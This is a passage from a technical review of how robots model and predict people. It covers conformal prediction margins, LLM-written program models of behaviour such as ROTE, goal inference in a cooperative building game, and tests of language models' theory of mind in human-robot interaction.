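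In a 9.6 by 5.4 m room with up to five people, the robot was at first too cautious because its predictions of where people might go filled most of the free space. The researchers fixed this by assuming that someone standing still wouldn't suddenly move fast. This brings back a firm assumption about people, which will be wrong whenever someone sets off in a hurry. The researchers also report near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and the people. Contrary to the model's assumption, people often adjusted their walking to the robot.

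Checking the fit can also help a black-box model. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applied the check to Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts traffic. In one test scene, a car entered a junction early while the cars around it stayed behind the stop line, and the network wrongly predicted that this car would stop too. With the confidence check, the robot car, approaching at 21 m/s, detected the danger 47.8 m (about 2.3 seconds) before the stop line. Without the check, it detected the danger 5.83 m before the line and crashed despite braking as hard as it could.

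### Margins calibrated on past errors

*Conformal prediction* takes a more direct approach and sets the safety margin from the sizes of past errors. An engineer collects n predictions, measures how far each was from what the person did, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. To allow a miss rate of ε, the margin is the error at rank

⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 recorded predictions and a 5% miss rate, this is the 95th smallest error. The next prediction will then fall within the margin with probability at least 95%, provided that the new case is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same mixture of situations. The method works with any predictor and needs no assumption about why people act. A poor human model simply produces a larger margin. But very low miss rates take a lot of data, since allowing one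 miss in a million requires at least 999,999 recorded cases.

Thumm, Frei and colleagues used this method to predict the positions of a person's joints from two camera images (*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, 2026). They divided each error by the network's predicted uncertainty, so the margin grows with that uncertainty. The resulting regions had 7.6 times less volume than those of a standard worst-case model, in which a person can move at 2 m/s in any direction. For a sphere, that means roughly half the radius.

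They bounded the rate of dangerous failures at 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, with 99.999% confidence. This is just below one per million hours, the upper limit of the safety level that collaborative robots commonly aim for. They say that meeting this limit is necessary but not sufficient for certification. The bound assumes that the person spends only 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. If failures rose in proportion to time spent there, the bound for someone who stayed the whole hour would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, some 25 times the limit.

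Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability is unlikely to hold in unfamiliar situations. Their system therefore checks for inputs unlike the training data and temporarily replaces them with its own earlier predictions. This reduced interruptions in real operation by 24%. The check has much the same purpose as inferring β, but it tests whether the input resembles the training data rather than whether the person is doing what the model predicted.

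A robot can also break the guarantee through its own behaviour. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that people respond to a robot's plan, so a new plan changes the prediction errors, and margins calibrated beforehand may be too narrow. Its method simulates how people would react to each plan and recalculates the margins. The margins then depend on how realistic the simulated people are, so the engineer again needs a good human model.

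Other methods adjust the margin during use. In the simplest version, each miss widens the margin and each success narrows it slightly. If a miss widens it by 19 cm and a success narrows it by 1 cm, the margin stays steady when one prediction in 20 misses. *CoCoNav* (2026) uses a more elaborate feedback rule and bounds the long-run rate of misses. The bound applies to all predictions together, so a robot that misses 20 times in 400 predictions meets a 5% target even if all 20 misses involve the same person.

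## Human models built from language models and programs

A robot that notices its model of a person no longer fits still has to find a better explanation. Bobu and colleagues' arm learned less from a push it couldn't explain, but it couldn't find a new explanation. In most of the methods described so far, engineers had to list the possible goals, features or biases in advance. A pretrained language model can suggest possibilities that nobody listed, because it has learned from large amounts of text how people tend to behave. The robot can then check which suggestions fit the person's actions. Centaur, by contrast, predicts choices without first proposing an explanation.

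### Routines written as programs

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, had a language model write short computer programs that might explain what someone is doing. They argue that much everyday behaviour is routine. For example, knowing that people wait for the green light and then go is usually enough to predict what a pedestrian at a crossing will do, without inferring that person's destination or beliefs.

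Their method, ROTE, starts from about 20 observed steps. The language model receives these steps and writes 30 Python programs, each of which takes a situation and returns an action. A program can keep an internal state, such as "heading for the wall" or "coming back", so it can return different actions in the same place. ROTE then gives each program a probability:

P(program | actions) ∝ P(program) × Π P(action | program)

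ROTE assigns probability 1 − ε to the action that a program returns and divides the remaining ε equally among the other actions. To predict the next action, it runs the programs and sums their predictions, weighted by each program's probability.

Suppose someone is walking right along a corridor with a green block ahead. The language model proposes "walk right to the wall, then back" with probability 0.2 and "fetch the green block" with probability 0.8. With ε = 0.1 and six possible actions, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one by 0.02. Both programs predict the first four steps correctly, so their probabilities stay the same. At the fifth step the person reaches the block and keeps walking, and the probability of the patrol program rises to 0.92. The robot now predicts that the person will turn round at the wall, although it has never seen them do so.

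ROTE resembles Laidlaw and Dragan's distribution over policies, described earlier, because each program is a complete policy. But their prior favours policies that earn a high reward, while ROTE's favours programs that a language model is likely to write. ROTE can therefore represent someone who patrols a room for no apparent reason. An inverse planner whose only possible goals are destinations would have to keep assigning this person a new one.

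P(program) is the product of the probabilities that the language model gave to each piece of code as it wrote the program. Every extra piece lowers the product, so the prior tends to favour short programs. Jha and colleagues justify this preference with Solomonoff's theory of induction, which gives higher probability to shorter programs that reproduce the data. They also found that shorter programs were associated with better predictions. However, the language model is given the person's actions before it writes the code. The same actions therefore count twice, once in the prior and once in the likelihood, which can make ROTE assign too much probability to its leading program.

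ROTE can fail in the same way as the pedestrian model with no term for puddles. If none of the 30 programs describes the person, ROTE still uses Bayes' rule to pick the least bad one. It has the language model replace a program only if that program predicted none of the 20 steps correctly. With six possible actions, a program that guessed at random would get at least one step right 97% of the time, and so would not be replaced.

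### Twenty steps of evidence

The main tests used a simulated grid with walls and coloured blocks. The researchers wrote ten scripts, such as patrolling the grid clockwise or carrying a green block to a corner. Ten people each acted out their own interpretation of every script for 30 steps. ROTE took the first 20 steps as input and predicted the steps that followed.

Jha and colleagues compared it with a language model that predicted actions directly and with AutoToM, which uses a language model to suggest goals and beliefs and then applies inverse planning. They tried each method with three small language models, and the table gives each method's best result.

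| Method | Accuracy several steps ahead, scripted agents | Accuracy several steps ahead, people | Accuracy one step ahead, simulated household |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 33% | 54% |
| Direct prediction | 34% | 18% | 33% |
| AutoToM | 20% | 16% | 5% |
| Random guessing | 17% | 17% | 5% |

ROTE predicted people's behavior about twice as well as chance, while the other two methods did barely better than chance. The 33% figure somewhat favors ROTE because it comes from the best of its four versions. The simplest version reached about 30%.

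The fourth method was a behaviour-cloning network trained on 900 recordings of the scripted agents, about 45,000 steps in all. ROTE still predicted people significantly better, both one step ahead (p < 0.05) and several steps ahead (p < 0.01). This doesn't show that programs reduce the data needed by a factor of 2,000, because the network had to learn from images, while ROTE received the coordinates of every object. ROTE's language model had also already learned from a great deal of text, which Jha and colleagues acknowledge includes many grid worlds and programs for agents in them. The 20 steps are what ROTE needs from each new person, and such data is often the hardest for a robot to get.

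The comparison with inverse planning is weaker. AutoToM scored zero with two of the three language models, which is worse than random guessing, so it probably failed to produce usable answers. The study also did not include an inverse planner with goals written for this grid, such as collecting all the green blocks, so it provides little evidence about how well inverse planning works when an engineer has chosen sensible goals.

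In another test, 25 people watched the same kind of recording and predicted the next five actions. Unlike ROTE, they first saw three other recordings of the same player. Overall, ROTE was about as accurate as they were. It did better on repetitive scripts, such as moving up when possible and otherwise down. People were much better at predicting a player who was moving all the pink blocks to a corner, where it helps to recognise the goal.

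After ROTE observed an agent for 20 steps in one grid layout, its programs also predicted that agent's behaviour in another layout better than any of the other methods did (p < 0.001), with no new calls to the language model. A fitted program runs quickly, which helps a robot that has to predict many steps ahead. But the agents in the grid test followed scripts written by the researchers. In the household simulator, language models controlled the agents, so ROTE's success there may partly reflect patterns of behaviour that language models share.

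The people in the grid had instructions to follow a routine, which is what ROTE assumes people do. The study is therefore good evidence that a robot can recognise a routine from very little data, but not that people at home follow routines closely enough for this to work. Even with these players, ROTE did best when the language model could write fairly open-ended code, and less well when it had to write a strict list of states and transitions. In the household, the strict form did significantly worse, and Jha and colleagues suggest that traditional inverse planning may suit such settings better.

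### A building partner with a hidden goal

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to infer a person's goal in a task based on the board game La Boca. A person and a robot arm take turns placing coloured pieces in a 4×4×4 grid. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side. The structure must match both pictures and use every piece. They can talk as they build.

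The robot knew of four pictures that the person might have, and began by treating them as equally likely. For each picture, the language model predicted what a person with that picture would do and judged how well the person's actual moves fitted. The robot then updated its beliefs:

P_new(picture) ∝ fit(actions, picture) × P(picture)

This is the inverse planning described in the first section, with a language model replacing the noisily rational model. The noisily rational model would require solving a separate planning problem for every picture, whereas the language model only gives a rough judgement. The language model also proposed the robot's moves, and a rule-based program rejected any that were physically impossible.

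Five graduate students each worked with three robots in random order. One robot ran the full system, another ran it without the estimate of the person's picture, and the third used a policy that had learned the task by self-play. The average score on the trust questionnaire was 68.6 before the experiment.

| Robot | Mean number of steps | People who finished | Mean trust score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
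| Language model with goal inference | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model without goal inference | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Learned policy | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

The mean of 10.2 steps includes unfinished attempts, so it probably understates how long the task would have taken. One person finished with the learned policy after nine steps, and the other four gave up in frustration after 8 to 14. In simulation, two of these policies finished all ten trials in an average of five steps. Self-play agents in Overcooked also did worse with people than with each other.

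Four of five people giving up is a large effect, even in a pilot study. The difference between the two language-model robots is much less convincing. It totals six steps across five people, and Mangalindan and colleagues report no significance test. Even if all five people had been faster with goal inference, a two-sided sign test, which counts only how many people were faster with each robot, would give p = 0.06. People also received a different picture with each robot, and some pictures may have been easier.

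The estimate also had little time to help. The robot updated it only after every second step, so it typically made two updates, the second about one step before the end. If each update made the true picture twice as likely relative to each of the others, its probability would rise from 0.25 to 0.40 and then to 0.57. In the experiment, the estimates also moved towards the correct picture on average, which suggests that the inference worked. Testing whether the inference saves steps would require more people and a longer task.

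### What the person believes about the robot

The 2016 driving planner assumed the other driver knew the car's plan. A robot with a *second-order* theory of mind estimates what the person believes about the robot. This matters because the same action can come from different beliefs. A pedestrian who takes a wide path around a delivery robot may dislike robots or expect this one to swerve.

Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, added the person's belief to the noisily rational model:

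P(a | m) ∝ exp(Q(a, m))

Here m is the person's model of how the robot moves. Suppose walking close past the robot is worth 2 more than going around it if the person expects the robot to stay still, but 1 less if they expect it to move unpredictably. The person then goes around with probability 0.12 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so observing a single detour multiplies the odds that they expect unpredictable movement by about six.

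In an online test of this method, people steered a character past a virtual robot that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed place or chased the player. Participants were told in advance which behaviour to expect and had to answer a question about it correctly. From the moves of 92 people, the method identified the right behaviour 45.2% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Most of its errors were between the two behaviours that make a robot safe to pass closely, or between the two that don't. A robot may need only to distinguish safe from unsafe behaviours to know that someone is wary of it.

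But the method inferred people's destinations no better than a simpler one that assumed people saw the robot as a stationary obstacle. The players also had correct beliefs about the robot, whereas a second-order model should be most useful when those beliefs are wrong.

In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) studied mistaken beliefs. People taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. The cards differed in colour, fill, number and shape, and the rule used one of these. For example, red cards might go in bin 1, blue cards in bin 2, and green cards in either. After every card, the learner made a statement about what it knew, and the teacher ended the session when they thought it had learned the rule.

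Teachers often keep showing cards that illustrate the rule and forget to rule out alternatives. Suppose the learner considers two rules equally likely. One puts red cards in bin 1 and blue cards in bin 2, and the other puts diamonds in bin 1 and ovals in bin 2. Another red diamond in bin 1 fits both rules, so the learner gains no information from it. A red oval in bin 1 rules out the shape rule and gives the learner one bit of information. A teacher who believes the learner already understands the rule is about colour has no reason to show the red oval.

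The second-order learner tracks what the teacher probably thinks it knows. When this differs from what it actually knows, the learner tells the teacher what they seem to be teaching and which alternative is still possible. Two comparison learners don't give this feedback. They sometimes make two statements about their own uncertainty instead of one, either when the second-order learner would have added its extra comment or at random.

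Thirty people taught all three learners. After two-statement feedback, they chose more informative cards with the second-order learner than with either comparison learner (p < 0.003 for both). After single-statement feedback, the second-order learner significantly outperformed only the learner with random timing. People rated its feedback more useful (3.62, compared with 3.14 for each of the others), but they were no more confident that it had understood them.

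There is only weak evidence that a learner needs fewer examples when they are more informative. The number of cards used did not differ significantly among the three learners overall (p < 0.082), although the second-order learner needed fewer than the comparison learner with the same timing (p < 0.044). Total teaching time and the number of cards placed after the learner knew the rule did not differ significantly. Callaghan and colleagues think the task was too simple, because many people found a good way to teach whichever learner they had.

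### Language models as stand-ins for human observers

A robot could also use a language model to predict how its behaviour would look to someone watching. If the predictions were reliable, engineers could evaluate thousands of plans without collecting human judgements. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo in this role in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*.

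The 20 test situations covered five settings and four kinds of behaviour. The model had to judge whether an observer would find a plan *explicable* (what they would expect, given the goal), *legible* (revealing which goal the robot has), *predictable* (revealing which plan it is following) or *obfuscatory* (hiding its goal among several). In one example, a robot called Fetch has to tuck in its arms and crouch before it drives, which may look strange to an observer who doesn't know this. One hundred people took part in a study to confirm that ordinary observers could answer such questions correctly.

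The language models did very well with the original descriptions. Verma and colleagues then added details that should not have changed the answer. In one version, the robot carries a label reading "Not a Legible robot", in print too small for the observer to read. The models' answers were very sensitive to such changes, and the researchers concluded that the apparent theory of mind was an illusion. A robot that relied on these models might choose a different plan because of an irrelevant sentence in the description of the room.

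These models date from 2023, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. More recent publications suggest that the problem has not disappeared. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, reviews the field and finds that most researchers remain sceptical, though some of the work he cites also tested older models, such as GPT-4o. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models play roles and put their thoughts into words before speaking. Even strong models did worse than people, especially at understanding false beliefs. Neither source is about robots, so an engineer's most useful check would be to test the model the robot will use on Verma and colleagues' altered scenes.

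Results from people working with language-model agents are more encouraging. In *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*, Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026) placed such agents in a game where players match the colours of boxes. Each player starts with a different tool, so nobody can finish alone. Without special training, the agents regularly took their partner's perspective, planned around the partner and asked for clarification. Participants reported positive experiences, although they wanted faster responses. Other language models identified these behaviours from records of the games, and their judgements showed fair to substantial agreement with those of human annotators. However, an agent can make a sensible remark about its partner without planning any better as a result.

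### Goal inference or knowledge of the task

*Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes predicting another agent from adapting to it. A person who notices that their opponent in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock will predict rock and play paper. A language model may predict rock and still choose the wrong move. A robot can also succeed because its language model provides general knowledge of how to build, cook or tidy a room, which helps whether or not the robot understands its partner.

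ROTE can be compared fairly cleanly with a method that used the same language models to predict actions directly. That method predicted people's actions at about the level of chance, so ROTE's advantage must come from turning the models' general knowledge into programs and checking them against what the person did. But a program doesn't have to contain a goal, and ROTE was weakest compared with people on scripts that had one. Its advantage is therefore evidence for a prior over routines rather than for goal inference.

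In the building task, the two language-model robots shared the same planner, conversation system and rule checker, so general knowledge can't explain the 1.2-step difference between them. It may explain much of their lead over the learned policy, which could not use anything the person said. The robot without goal inference could still consult the history of moves and talk to its partner, so it may have worked out the goal without estimating it separately.

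The human partners probably also did much of the coordinating. When language-model planners controlled both players in simulation, they finished only six of ten trials within the 15-step limit, and the average was 12 steps. When paired with a person, each of the two language-model robots finished every trial in about half as many steps.

A larger study could separate these explanations by changing only the estimate the planner receives. One robot would get the person's true picture, another the inferred probabilities, and a third a randomly chosen picture. If the true picture saved hardly any steps compared with no estimate, better goal inference couldn't help much in this task. If the random picture did no harm, the planner would evidently be using the estimate very little.
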